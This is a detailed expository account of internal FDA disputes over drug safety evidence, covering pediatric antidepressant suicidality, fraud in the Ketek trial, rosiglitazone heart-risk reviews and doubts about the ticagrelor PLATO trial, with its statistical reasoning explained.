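Safety reviewers can present their findings to outside experts at an advisory committee meeting, but FDA managers choose who speaks and what the committee members read beforehand. In January 2003 a committee voted on the antibiotic telithromycin without knowing that FDA inspectors suspected fraud in the drug's main safety study. In February 2004 another committee discussed antidepressants for children without hearing an FDA scientist's analysis linking the drugs to suicidal behavior.

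### Mosholder's analysis

Andrew Mosholder, a child psychiatrist, had reviewed psychiatric drugs at the FDA for almost ten years before moving to the Office of Drug Safety. In May 2003 GlaxoSmithKline sent the agency an analysis of its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil), in which children on the drug had more suicidal thoughts and acts than children on placebo. The psychiatric drugs division asked Mosholder whether other antidepressants had the same problem. An FDA reviewer had already raised this concern about Zoloft in 1996, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *FDA's Role in Protecting the Public Health* (2005).

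The sponsors had designed their trials to test whether the drugs worked, and nobody had asked the children about suicide in a consistent way. In July 2003 the division therefore told eight more sponsors to search their side-effect records for word fragments such as "suic", "overdos" and "hang". The sponsors had to discard false matches, such as "acute" in a search for "cut", and classify the rest without knowing which treatment each child had received.

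Mosholder (2004), in *Suicidality in pediatric clinical trials with paroxetine and other antidepressant drugs*, pooled 22 trials of nine drugs. Of 2,298 children on a drug, 74 had a suicide-related event (3.2%), against 34 of 1,952 on placebo (1.7%). None of the children died by suicide. The sponsors had classed 78 of the events as serious, 54 on a drug and 24 on placebo. In the trials of depression, the relative risk of a serious event was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.2), and there was about one extra serious event for every 12 years of treatment. At that rate, 100,000 depressed children taking the drugs for eight weeks, a common length for these trials, would have about 1,300 extra serious events.

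Fluoxetine (Prozac) was the only one of the drugs that the FDA had approved for depression in children. It was also one of only two with a relative risk below 1, at 0.9 (0.3 to 2.3). Mosholder recommended that the FDA discourage doctors from giving the unapproved drugs to depressed children until better analyses were ready.

### Why managers took him off the agenda

Mosholder had reported the association inside the agency in September 2003, and his superiors praised the work. He was due to present it to the committee on February 2, 2004. In December 2003, British regulators advised against treating depressed children with SSRIs, the main class of antidepressants, except for fluoxetine. That month Thomas Laughren, a manager in the psychiatric drugs division, objected to Mosholder's methods at a planning meeting and wanted experts at Columbia University to reclassify the events first.

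On January 6 the division's director, Russell Katz, told Mosholder that he would not be presenting his analysis. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley questions FDA about information on antidepressants, suicide* (2004), Katz's reasons were that Mosholder had reached a different conclusion from the Office of New Drugs and that his data were incomplete. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, later defended the decision. California Healthline's *FDA Official Admits Agency Withheld Report on Antidepressants and Suicide in Children* reports that he called the data "not ripe" and warned that patients could die if the agency mistakenly discouraged too many of them from taking the drugs.

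Temple's concern was serious, but it does not explain everything the managers did. According to the Senate Finance Committee, someone suggested that Mosholder might be able to present if he changed his recommendations, and drafted new ones for him. He refused. If the data were too unreliable to show the advisory committee, softening the recommendations would not have fixed that.

The Office of New Drugs also wanted Mosholder to present "reporting rates", the number of suicidal events that doctors and others had reported to the FDA divided by the number of prescriptions. He refused this too, because most side effects are never reported and the rates would have looked reassuringly low. Managers gave him scripted answers in case a committee member asked about his analysis. The FDA (2004) agenda for February 2 lists him as speaking on the office's data resources for studying suicidal events.

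The day before the meeting, newspapers reported that the agency had barred Mosholder from presenting his findings. Deseret News' *FDA scientist barred from giving anti-depressant report* cited sources inside the FDA. The agency then opened an inquiry, which it told Senator Grassley was meant to determine whether someone had improperly disclosed sensitive information. Employees told Grassley's staff that it was a hunt for the leaker and they were afraid. Grassley later said Mosholder had been threatened with prosecution "like Martha Stewart", the businesswoman convicted of lying to federal investigators.

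The committee nevertheless asked for stronger warnings as soon as possible, according to Psychiatry Online's *FDA Poised to Intensify Suicide Warnings on SSRIs* (2004). In March the FDA asked manufacturers to warn doctors to watch patients for worsening depression and suicidal thoughts.

### What the reclassification could settle

Mosholder thought the Columbia review was worth doing but unlikely to remove the association. Random errors in classification usually weaken a real effect. If 4% of children on a drug and 2% on placebo have suicidal events, and the sponsors wrongly count another 1% in each group, the relative risk appears to be 5/3, or 1.67, instead of 2. A false association of the size he had found would require errors that systematically favored one group.

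His supervisors had a better objection than random error. Side effects may have revealed who was taking the real drug (Trontell, 2004, *Office of Drug Safety Cover Memorandum*). This could have influenced decisions about who stayed in the trials, leaving more of the sickest children in the drug groups. The investigators had also not asked about or recorded self-harm consistently. Waiting for the review by experts at Columbia could not resolve these doubts, the strongest about the data, because the experts could only reread the descriptions of events. They could not recover an event that nobody had recorded or find out how a child who had dropped out would have fared.

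Trontell and another supervisor, Mark Avigan, also rejected the preference for fluoxetine because the confidence interval did not rule out a doubling of the risk. But they shared Mosholder's concern and wanted it communicated widely to doctors and parents.

Columbia's results were ready by August. The experts confirmed 61 of the 78 serious events as definitely suicidal and judged another 13 to be self-injury of unknown intent. They also counted 16 events that the sponsors had not considered serious and 18 that a wider search had turned up. Tarek Hammad of the psychiatric drugs division reanalyzed the trials with these 95 cases. Mosholder's comparison of the two analyses, issued with a memo by Seligman and Trontell (2004), in *Office of Drug Safety Cover Memorandum*, gives these relative risks:

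| Trials | Mosholder, serious events | Hammad, Columbia classification |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.89 (1.18–3.04) | 1.78 (1.14–2.77) |
| Depression, all drugs | 1.95 (1.19–3.21) | 1.71 (1.05–2.77) |
| Depression, SSRIs only | 1.87 (1.10–3.18) | 1.41 (0.84–2.37) |
| Paroxetine | 2.19 (0.92–5.24) | 2.65 (1.00–7.02) |
| Venlafaxine | 1.80 (0.52–6.20) | 4.97 (1.09–22.72) |
| Fluoxetine | 0.88 (0.32–2.44) | 0.92 (0.39–2.19) |

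The overall result hardly changed, but the result for SSRIs in depression was no longer statistically significant. This gives some support to the managers' caution, because Mosholder's advice was mainly about depressed children. The estimates for individual drugs changed a lot, as one would expect with so few events.

Mosholder presented this comparison at a second committee meeting in September, and the members voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning. In October the FDA ordered one for all antidepressants, including fluoxetine. *Risk of Adverse Behavioral Effects With Pediatric use of Antidepressants* gives the relative risk from the agency's final analysis as 1.95 (1.28 to 2.98). Unlike the British, the agency did not forbid the drugs to children. Under the label, doctors were to weigh the risk against the child's need, according to MDedge's *Antidepressants raise suicide risk, data show*.

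Waiting for the reclassification before telling doctors which drugs to avoid was defensible, but keeping the analysis from the committee was much harder to defend. Laughren could have spoken after Mosholder and explained why he distrusted the numbers, and the members were there to judge such disagreements. The delay probably did less damage than it might have, because the committee asked for warnings even without seeing the analysis, but the managers could not have counted on that.

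### Did the warning do harm?

Temple's fear that warnings would put people off treatment led to a long dispute. Psychiatry Online reported that the number of young patients filling antidepressant prescriptions fell sharply within about two months of the February meeting, well before the boxed warning. The figures came from Medco, which managed drug benefits for 3.5 million people under 18.

In 2007 the statistician Robert Gibbons and colleagues linked falling prescriptions to a 14% rise in the US youth suicide rate between 2003 and 2004. Critics replied that national prescribing to young people had barely fallen in 2004 and dropped mainly in 2005, when suicides declined. The Medco figures suggest an earlier fall, so the timing of the drop is uncertain. In 2014 Christine Lu and colleagues found that poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by about a fifth among adolescents after the warnings,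 but completed suicides did not change. Other researchers doubted that these poisonings were a good measure of suicide attempts.

Temple may have been right that warnings could lead to deaths, but national trends are weak evidence because so much else changes from year to year. The trials were too small and too short to show whether the drugs prevented or caused deaths. The FDA extended the warning to young adults in 2007.

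### Study 3014

The telithromycin case involved possible fraud as well as scientific disagreement. Aventis, which became Sanofi-Aventis in 2004, applied in 2000 to sell the antibiotic as Ketek for pneumonia, bronchitis, sinusitis and sore throat. One of roughly 3,000 patients in the first trials had developed severe liver damage resembling that from Trovan, an antibiotic that had been linked to dozens of deaths.

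One case in 3,000 patients is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540. David Ross, the FDA's safety reviewer for Ketek, assumed that the drug might reach 10 million prescriptions a year, which would mean between about 80 and 19,000 cases of severe liver damage. In April 2001, an advisory committee asked for safety data from many more patients, and the FDA then requested a large study.

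Aventis enrolled more than 24,000 patients in this trial, Study 3014, in less than four months, at over 1,800 sites that averaged about 13 patients each. Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in Gadsden, Alabama, enrolled more than 400, and Aventis paid her $400 for each. Ann Marie Cisneros inspected her site for the company running the trial for Aventis, and described what she found in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Adequacy of FDA to Assure the Safety of the Nation's Drug* (2007). Another site in the same town had enrolled 12 patients. Kirkman-Campbell had enrolled patients minutes apart and on days when her office was closed. She had also enrolled her entire staff, and one consent form was an obvious forgery.

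Cisneros reported her findings to Aventis and testified that the company knew of the fraud. Aventis said it had not suspected fraud. Kirkman-Campbell pleaded guilty in October 2003 and received a 57-month prison sentence.

### What the January 2003 committee did not know

FDA inspectors visited Kirkman-Campbell's site in October 2002 and referred it to the agency's criminal investigators. In December they inspected two more of the largest sites. They found violations of the study's rules at all three, and several inspection staff wanted to inspect more sites.

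The advisory committee had been told none of this when it met on January 8, 2003. The FDA presented Study 3014 along with early side-effect reports from other countries, and most members voted in favor of approving Ketek for pneumonia, bronchitis and sinusitis. In October 2006, the members received a letter from the Senate Finance Committee (2007). Three of the seven who replied said they had relied heavily on the study, and several had not known of its problems until they received the letter.

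Ross attended the meeting and said nothing about the fraud. His supervisors had told the staff that they would not discuss it with the committee, and he testified that he would have been fired immediately if he had raised it.

The FDA's commissioner, von Eschenbach (2007), defended the agency by saying that inspectors had seen only three of 1,800 sites and that their findings were preliminary. The agency often excludes one bad site and keeps the rest of the trial's data. Its policy is also not to reveal pending investigations, so managers could not raise the matter in public.

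The argument about one bad site had some merit, because Kirkman-Campbell's patients were less than 2% of the total and removing them would hardly have changed the results. The more worrying possibility was that Aventis's monitoring had failed at every site. All three inspections had found violations, which was a reason to suspect this.

Secrecy was a weaker excuse for withholding the findings, because on March 3 the FDA told the same committee in a closed session that there were "unresolved inspectional issues" with the study. Ross pointed out that the investigation was still open then, so managers could have held a closed session before the vote or postponed the meeting.

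### Approval without the safety study

Later that January, despite the committee's vote, the FDA declined to approve Ketek for the time being and asked Aventis for more information about the study. Inspectors visited five more sites, bringing the total to eight. They found serious problems with the data at four of the eight and an unqualified investigator at a fifth. In March 2004 the FDA's inspection division concluded that Aventis's monitoring had missed these problems and that no site's data could be trusted. A week later, on April 1, the agency approved Ketek for all three illnesses.

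Von Eschenbach testified that the FDA had disregarded Study 3014 and relied on other trials and on side-effect reports from 36 countries, where patients had used the drug about 3.7 million times. FDA staff could not name for the Senate investigators any other new antibiotic whose safety the agency had judged mainly on such reports. The reports were useful for discovering harms and showed, for example, that Ketek could worsen myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The first US label warned of this. Study 3014 had been meant to determine whether severe liver damage was rare, but the reports could not show that it was, because doctors fail to report most cases.

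Managers also probably did not ignore the study completely. Ross read the House Committee on Energy and Commerce a March 2006 e-mail in which Sandra Kweder wrote that the reviewing division "did not completely ignore the data from the 3014 study". The FDA also cited the study in a public advisory about Ketek and the liver.

The agency received its first report of fatal liver failure in a patient taking Ketek in February 2005. In January 2006 a medical journal described three patients in North Carolina with serious liver damage, one of whom had died. That May the safety office calculated that doctors had reported 23 cases of acute liver failure for every 10 million Ketek prescriptions. By the same calculation, the rate was 2.1 to 6.6 for four competing antibiotics and 58 for Trovan.

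These were reporting rates, the kind of figure that Mosholder had refused to present. They are more informative for comparing similar drugs, because underreporting affects all of them. News coverage may have prompted doctors to report more Ketek cases, but it would have had to more than triple reporting to explain the gap. Ross estimated a true rate of about 1 in 43,000 prescriptions by assuming that doctors report one case in ten. That assumption is a guess, and the comparison with other drugs is stronger evidence. John Jenkins of the Office of New Drugs told The Wall Street Journal that Ketek's liver problems looked "not all that different" from those of similar antibiotics.

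### The June 2006 meeting and the label cuts

By June, several safety reviewers were alarmed. Fierce Healthcare's *FDA officials worried over Ketek* quotes a message in which David Graham urged withdrawal and wrote that "we're flying blind as far as safety goes". Later that month, the director of CDER met with 30 or 40 staff and invited von Eschenbach, then acting commissioner. Ross testified that von Eschenbach compared the FDA to a football team and said that anyone who discussed Ketek's problems outside the agency would be "traded".

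Von Eschenbach told the House committee that Ross had misunderstood. He said he had wanted a "locker room" where people could argue vigorously and with mutual respect. He supported employees' legal right to speak to Congress, but said it was not helpful when people stayed out of the internal debate and then expressed their opinions independently. Ross and his colleagues had already taken part in that debate by warning senior managers in writing in February, and Ross said nothing had happened.

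Ross resigned in November 2006, according to FDAnews' *Ketek Fallout May Be Just the Beginning of Drug Review Scrutiny*, and moved to the Department of Veterans Affairs. He blamed six managers by name for the approval. Four of them were among the five officials who signed *Ketek* (Soreth, Cox and colleagues, 2007), the FDA's reply in a medical journal.

The agency strengthened Ketek's liver warning in June 2006. In December two advisory committees, meeting jointly, voted 17 to 2 that the evidence no longer supported its use for bronchitis and sinusitis. The FDA removed both uses on February 12, 2007, the day before Ross testified to the House, and kept the drug available for pneumonia with a boxed warning.

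Part of the reason, besides liver damage, was that Aventis had tested Ketek in noninferiority trials, which check that a new drug is not much worse than an older one. John Powers, another former FDA scientist, testified that most placebo-controlled trials in sinusitis and bronchitis had failed to show that antibiotics helped. Patients usually recover anyway, so two useless drugs can look equally good. Even a small risk of liver failure is too much for a drug with no proven benefit.

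### What a committee can check

Advisory committee members can reanalyze the numbers they receive. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist, told the House committee that he had read the FDA's briefing on the diabetes drug muraglitazar online the day before an advisory committee meeting in September 2005. He noticed more heart attacks, strokes and deaths among patients on the drug. The advisory committee, which included no cardiologist, voted 8 to 1 in favor of the drug. Nissen and colleagues published their own analysis within weeks, and the company abandoned the drug.

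Members can also reject the question the agency asks them. In February 2006 the FDA asked a committee only how to study the heart risks of drugs for attention deficit disorder. Nissen, a member, proposed a boxed warning instead, and the committee supported it by 8 votes to 7.

Neither method would have exposed the problems with Study 3014, because invented patients look like real ones in a summary table. A list of enrollment by site would have helped, since a doctor with 400 patients stands out when the average is 13. Members could also have asked whether inspectors had found problems or whether any reviewer disagreed with the presentation. But such questions work only if staff are free to answer them, and Mosholder had a script, while Ross expected to lose his job.

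Ross wanted the FDA to publish all its reviews immediately after each decision, but that would be too late to inform an advisory committee, which votes before the decision. FDA staff suggested more direct remedies to the Senate Finance Committee. The agency could let dissenting reviewers present their views to the advisory committee, and it could postpone the meeting until it had resolved any doubts about the integrity of the data.

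## Rosiglitazone and ticagrelor: reviewers who re-examined trial records, 2006–2025

Advisory committee members usually see a trial's results in tables, but FDA reviewers can go back to the records behind them. Cohen (2010) explains in *Rosiglitazone* that rules dating from the 1950s require companies to submit the case report on every patient. The agency has never had the staff to read more than a fraction of these reports. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA medical officer, read several hundred from a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, and later challenged the data behind the heart drug ticagrelor. Both times he concluded that errors in the sponsor's trial had made its drug look better than it was. An independent check later contradicted his conclusion about rosiglitazone, and the argument over ticagrelor continues.

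### A boxed warning for heart failure

The FDA approved rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, in May 1999 on evidence that it lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. The agency's medical reviewer supported approval but worried about weight gain and cholesterol, and asked for a study of the drug's long-term effects on the heart. GlaxoSmithKline designed the resulting trial mainly to measure blood sugar control. John Jenkins, who had signed the approval, conceded in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *FDA's Role in the Evaluation of Avandia's Safety* (2009) that the trial was never specifically a study of heart attacks. European regulators asked for a separate heart trial, called RECORD.

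The first internal dispute was about heart failure. On February 22, 2006, an FDA safety evaluator recommended a boxed warning about it, and Rosemary Johann-Liang, deputy director of the evaluator's division, signed the memo. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley asks FDA to account for its response to scientific dissent* (2007), several sources said that two senior managers in the Office of New Drugs then reprimanded her director, who reprimanded her. She could no longer sign anything about Avandia and had to consult her director before recommending a major action on any other drug.

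In an interview for *Diabetes Drug Still Has Heart Risks, Doctors Warn* (Saul and Harris, 2007), Johann-Liang confirmed the account and added that managers had ordered her to retract her approval of the warning. The FDA said it was investigating. She had left her post by July. That month, the Senate Finance Committee's *Senators reveal effort by the FDA to suppress scientific dissent* (2007) described a second case, in which managers took a medical officer in the Office of New Drugs off the review of Avandia's heart risks at about the time of the 2006 memo. The officer had worked on this class of drugs for about six years and had also favored the boxed warning.

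On May 23, 2007, the FDA asked for the warning that Johann-Liang had supported 15 months earlier. Commissioner von Eschenbach explained that doctors were still prescribing the drug to patients with significant heart failure despite the existing warnings. *Thiazolidinediones* summarizes an analysis of four trials that put the relative risk of heart failure at 2.09 (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 2.88). The later argument about rosiglitazone was over heart attacks and did not weaken Johann-Liang's case about heart failure.

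### The 2007 meta-analysis and the split between offices

Two days before the FDA asked for that warning, Steven Nissen and his colleague Kathy Wolski published a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 42 trials. They found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.03 to 1.98). They could do this because GlaxoSmithKline had agreed to post its recent trials online to settle a lawsuit over its antidepressant paroxetine, the drug that prompted Mosholder's analysis.

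The FDA already had similar figures. In August 2006 the company had sent it a pooled analysis in which the risk rose from about 1.5% to 2%, and the agency's statisticians later calculated a relative risk of about 1.4. An increase of half a percentage point would mean 5,000 more heart attacks for every million patients like those in the trials. The company had also submitted a large observational study that found no such increase, and FDA officials said they were still trying to reconcile the two when Nissen published.

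At the House hearing, some members complained that Nissen had left out trials in which nobody had a heart attack. This objection was weak because such trials cannot show which drug causes more heart attacks, although omitting them does make heart attacks look more common than they are. A better objection was that most of the trials he included were short and not designed to detect heart attacks. The lower limit of the confidence interval was 1.03, so a handful of misclassified patients could have made the result nonsignificant.

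GlaxoSmithKline rushed out interim results from its RECORD trial. Patients on rosiglitazone had more heart attacks than the comparison group, 43 against 37, but fewer deaths from heart disease and stroke, 29 against 35. Neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. In July 2007 an advisory committee voted 20 to 3 that the drug raised the risk of heart problems.

The two FDA offices then disagreed about what to do. According to Pouwels and van Grootheest (2012), in *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA. What should we learn?*, the safety office called for withdrawal that October. Its staff admitted that the risk was unproven but thought it was serious enough to act on. The Office of New Drugs wanted a stronger label and a new trial. In November, Janet Woodcock, the director of CDER, kept the drug on the market and added a boxed warning about heart risks.

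### Marciniak reads the case reports

RECORD was complete by 2009. Its 4,447 patients had taken either rosiglitazone with one older diabetes drug or two older drugs together, for an average of five and a half years. In the rosiglitazone group, 321 of 2,220 patients died of or were hospitalized for cardiovascular disease, compared with 323 of 2,227 in the other group. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives a hazard ratio, a kind of relative risk that accounts for timing, of 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) for heart attacks alone.

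RECORD was an open-label trial, meaning doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug. To limit the resulting bias, two physicians who did not know the treatment decided whether each reported event counted, a process called adjudication. Before that, doctors at each site reported deaths and hospital stays on paper forms, and a contractor assembled the files, removed the drug names and sent them to the adjudicators (Mahaffey and colleagues, 2013). Blinding the adjudicators could not correct bias in what the doctors reported. If a doctor who trusted rosiglitazone attributed a patient's chest pain to indigestion, the adjudicators might never receive a file.

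In October 2009 managers asked Marciniak to review the heart events. One patient's records ran to 1,438 pages, so he reviewed only a subset of 549 patients, 278 on rosiglitazone and 271 in the comparison group. He chose 100 of them at random, and the rest were patients whose events had caused disputes during adjudication.

He found 70 serious problems, and by his count about four in five favored rosiglitazone. Some involved missing information or mishandled data. The clearest examples were eight patients, all taking rosiglitazone, whose records described a possible heart event that nobody had referred for adjudication. The physicians never saw these events, so they could not count them.

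Marciniak argued that a few such cases mattered because the trial had recorded so few heart attacks. He calculated that about 15 more in the rosiglitazone group would raise the relative risk to 1.4 and make it statistically significant. His figures imply only about 60 heart attacks in each group, so 15 more would be an increase of about a quarter but would involve fewer than 1% of the patients on the drug. GlaxoSmithKline replied that FDA inspectors had found no systemic problem that would undermine the trial.

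### How rereading can create a bias

A biased trial would contain errors that mostly favor one drug, but a biased search for errors can produce the same pattern. BioCentury's *FDA considering lifting Avandia REMS* (2013) reports that Karen Murry Mahoney, another FDA medical officer, later pointed out that Marciniak had presented his case reviews as blinded when they were not. He had apparently blacked out the drug names himself and then judged the same files.

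In an invented trial of a harmless drug, each group has 60 recorded heart attacks. The records for each group omit ten real heart attacks and include ten false ones, so the errors cancel out. A reviewer who suspects the drug and knows who took it may search hardest for missed heart attacks in the drug group and false ones in the other group. If he finds eight of every ten errors of those kinds but only two of every ten of the opposite kinds, he will report 16 errors in the drug's favor and 4 against it, a ratio of four to one. If he corrects only those errors, the drug group will have 66 heart attacks (60 + 8 − 2) and the other group 54 (60 + 2 − 8), and the harmless drug will seem to raise the risk by 22%.

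This can happen even when the reviewer is honest, because case reports are long and often ambiguous, and people read more carefully when they expect to find something.

Marciniak's choice of files also meant that nobody could apply his 13% error rate to the whole trial, since disputed cases presumably contain more errors than ordinary ones. The 100 random files avoided this problem, but at RECORD's rates only about three of those patients would have had a heart attack.

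His eight unreferred cases were still worth knowing about, and a reviewer looking for what he called needles in a haystack has to start where they are likely to be. But someone else had to remove the drug names and search both groups the same way to find out whether such errors changed the result.

### Both sides before the committee

Unlike in Mosholder's case, the FDA published its reviewers' dissent before the advisory committee met on rosiglitazone in July 2010. In the 765-page briefing document, some reviewers argued that rosiglitazone offered no benefit over its competitor pioglitazone (Actos) and should be taken off the market, as Walker and Phend (2010) reported in *Pull Controversial Drug from Market, Say Some FDA Staff*. Marciniak told the committee that it could not rely on RECORD for evidence of safety. Ellis Unger, a more senior cardiologist in the same office, publicly disagreed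 with him. Pink Sheet's *FDA's Marciniak vs. Unger* (2010) attributed their dispute partly to different views on how far a reviewer should go in analyzing a sponsor's data.

The open argument did not produce agreement. Twelve of the 33 members voted to withdraw the drug, ten voted for new limits on its use, and ten would have kept it on sale with its existing label or a revised one, according to Pink Sheet and BioCentury's *FDA's Avandia problem* (2010). But the members knew which reviewers disagreed and why, and could question them. After hearing the contested analysis and the case against it, only a minority voted for withdrawal, the most drastic option.

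The FDA's offices still disagreed, as they had in 2007. Jenkins opposed new restrictions, as RPM Report's *Regulating in Real Time* (2010) describes, and the safety office wanted withdrawal. In September Woodcock again chose a middle course, according to Pink Sheet's *Anatomy Of The Avandia Decision* (2010). She wrote in a memo, quoted in Cardiovascular Business' *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve*, that the evidence of harm was "not robust or consistent" but that there were "multiple signals of concern" and nothing reliable to refute them. The FDA used powers Congress had granted in 2007 to sharply limit who could receive the drug. European regulators suspended it. US prescriptions fell from 5.1 million in 2008 to about 12,600 in 2012.

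Woodcock also told GlaxoSmithKline to arrange an independent re-adjudication of RECORD using the patients' records. An official told MDedge that the aim was to catch events that nobody had properly referred for adjudication, the kind of error Marciniak had reported. At the same time, she ended TIDE, a trial that would have compared rosiglitazone directly with pioglitazone.

### The re-adjudication and the reversal

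The Duke Clinical Research Institute re-adjudicated the rosiglitazone trial because the FDA could not fully do so itself, according to Pink Sheet's *Avandia Trial Re-Adjudication Beyond FDA's Abilities, Agency Officials Say* (2013). Duke's reviewers found only a few more events and confirmed the original result. Preston Dunnmon, an FDA medical reviewer, called their work comprehensive and saw no convincing evidence that anyone had manipulated the outcomes, according to MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data*.

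Marciniak rejected the result in several memos, which the FDA published in its briefing document for a new committee meeting in June 2013. He argued that the underlying data were unreliable and that Duke depended on drug company money. He also brought up a disgraced Duke scientist who had nothing to do with the institute. NEJM's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View of Avandia* (2013) quotes the reply by three senior officials, including Unger. They wrote that nobody had assigned or requested the memos, defended his right to file them, and called his language about colleagues unprofessional.

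The attack on Duke's reputation was a poor argument. His point about the data was better, because the new reviewers, like the Columbia experts who reclassified the antidepressant cases, could judge only what someone had written down. Even an FDA reviewer who praised Duke's work wrote that there was "no amount of analytical rigor that can compensate for a weak trial design". But a death is much harder to overlook than a mild heart attack, so the managers reasonably found the data on deaths most reassuring.

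The committee's makeup had also changed. About half of the 33 members from 2010 did not return, and by a rough early count most of those had voted to restrict or withdraw the drug. Thirteen members now voted to modify the restrictions, according to Healio's *FDA panel in favor of modifying restrictions on Avandia* (2013). In November the FDA removed the limits on prescribing, saying that RECORD did "not confirm the signal of increased risk" (quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia*, 2013). It kept a training program for prescribers, although its reviewers, when polled, had favored ending the whole scheme, according to Citeline's *FDA Polled Review Staff On Avandia REMS Changes*. The FDA ended the training program in 2015.

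The reversal counts against Marciniak's main conclusion. He had suspected that unreported events would overturn the trial's result, but a broader search by people without his expectations did not find enough of them. The reversal also weakens the safety office's case for withdrawal. Pouwels and van Grootheest had noted that an office with the power to act alone would have taken rosiglitazone off the market in 2007, but after 2013 that is no longer an obvious argument for giving the office that power.

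But the reversal did not show that rosiglitazone was harmless. RECORD's range for heart attacks, 0.80 to 1.63, includes both no effect and the 43% increase that Nissen had reported. In 2008 the FDA had begun asking makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out a relative risk above 1.3 in trials after approval. RECORD's main result would have met that limit, but its result for heart attacks alone would not. RECORD also could not settle the safety office's argument that patients could take pioglitazone instead, because nobody in the trial was assigned to pioglitazone and the FDA had canceled TIDE. The 2010 restrictions may still have been the right decision, because patients had a substitute and so had little to lose if the suspicion turned out to be wrong.

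### PLATO's American patients

Marciniak's other major dispute began while the FDA was still arguing about RECORD. AstraZeneca had developed ticagrelor (Brilinta) for people with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Ticagrelor keeps platelets from clumping, as does clopidogrel, an older drug that would soon be sold as a cheap generic. AstraZeneca therefore had to show that ticagrelor was better.

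PLATO, a trial of 18,624 patients in 43 countries, seemed to show that ticagrelor worked better than clopidogrel. After a year, 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor had died of vascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke, against 11.7% on clopidogrel. Doctors would have to treat about 53 people for a year to prevent one such event. But among patients in the United States, the risk was 27% higher on ticagrelor than on clopidogrel (Doshi, 2024, *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial*).

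Some countries' results will contradict the overall result by chance. Suppose a country has 700 patients in each group and ticagrelor works there exactly as well as in the whole trial. By the usual approximation, it will still look no better than clopidogrel about one time in eight, and at least 27% worse about one time in 300. A result that extreme is more likely to appear somewhere among 43 countries, but the FDA had a particular reason to care about American patients and did not single them out because of their result.

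AstraZeneca blamed aspirin, which American doctors prescribed at much higher doses. In July 2010 an advisory committee voted 7 to 1 for approval and urged the FDA to require another trial in the United States. The agency instead asked the company for a fuller analysis of the aspirin explanation and assigned Marciniak to review it.

He was not persuaded, and came to doubt the whole trial. In 2011 he recommended against approval in a 47-page review. He wrote that the data were so poor that, "at best", the drug's true effect was the one seen in the American results, which would make the drug inferior to clopidogrel. He also called the application the worst he had seen for completeness and for the accuracy of the sponsor's answers.

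Marciniak's managers approved ticagrelor that year. A senior official reasoned that it deserved approval whether the American result was due to chance or to aspirin. This was sensible if one of those explanations was right, since the drug would then work for patients on low doses of aspirin. But it did not address Marciniak's third explanation, that the favorable results from other countries were wrong. The disagreement became public. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) lists ticagrelor among the drugs whose approval packages record a dispute over approval itself.

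### The BMJ investigations

Victor Serebruany, a platelet researcher whom the FDA had consulted before the approval, pursued similar doubts for years. He filed a whistleblower lawsuit in 2012, and the Justice Department opened an investigation the next year. It closed the case in August 2014 and later told Doshi that the allegations had "lacked sufficient merit". The trial's leaders said this should end any doubt about the results. A decision not to join a lawsuit is too weak as evidence to end all doubt, but investigators had looked and had not found a case they wanted to bring.

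Doshi, an editor at the medical journal The BMJ, obtained trial data under a freedom of information request and published the results in December 2024. Doctors at the trial sites had reported heart attacks in 504 patients on ticagrelor and 548 on clopidogrel. After adjudication, the ticagrelor count was still 504, but the clopidogrel count had risen to 593. If the two groups were about equal in size, the relative risk was 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) before adjudication, which chance could explain, and 0.85 (0.76 to 0.95) afterward. Ticagrelor's statistically significant advantage therefore depended on the heart attacks that adjudicators added.

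Adjudicators are supposed to find events that site doctors miss, and these adjudicators were meant to be blinded, so the additions may have been correct. The one-sided change is still odd, and Doshi found others like it. The adjudicators could not resolve major disagreements about the cause of 20 deaths, 17 of them among patients on clopidogrel. If each death were equally likely to be in either group, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 400 times. In six of the 20 cases, the final classification changed whether the death counted toward the main result, each time in ticagrelor's favor.

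The records of deaths also had problems. PLATO's main publication reported 905 deaths, but an internal company report gave 983. Of the 78 additional deaths, 33 had occurred after the follow-up period, and the trial's staff had discovered the other 45 after patients withdrew their consent. An investigator at one site in Southeast Asia was almost certain that no patient had died there, but the data sent to the FDA included four deaths at that site. The journal that had published PLATO did not dispute that the article had omitted deaths, but its editor doubted that a correction would affect medical practice and noted that the FDA had approved the drug using these data.

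However, the caution about Marciniak's rereading also applies to Doshi and Serebruany, who were looking for problems in a large trial. Anyone who examines enough tables will find some strange splits by chance. The one-in-400 calculation would be more convincing if somebody had specified that comparison in advance.

Critics had a reason for one of their comparisons, because AstraZeneca monitored most of the trial sites itself. In all four countries where only outside contractors monitored the sites (Georgia, Israel, Russia and the United States), ticagrelor did worse than clopidogrel. The trial's leaders pointed to an analysis by two academic statisticians that found no reason to suspect the monitors. Doshi discovered that its lead author, Kevin Carroll, had been AstraZeneca's chief statistician and had presented PLATO to the FDA's committee. Carroll said he had sold his financial interests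 in the company before submitting the paper. The analysis did not directly compare the sites the company monitored with the rest, a comparison that Carroll told Doshi "makes absolutely no sense".

AstraZeneca declined an interview, said it had "nothing to add", and referred Doshi to its 2014 statement. In June 2025 The BMJ published a second investigation. According to BMJ Group's summary, it found serious misreporting in platelet studies that had also supported the approval. By then, ticagrelor had been on the market for fourteen years and was facing generic competition, according to Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca faces new allegations over trial data for blood thinner Brilinta*.

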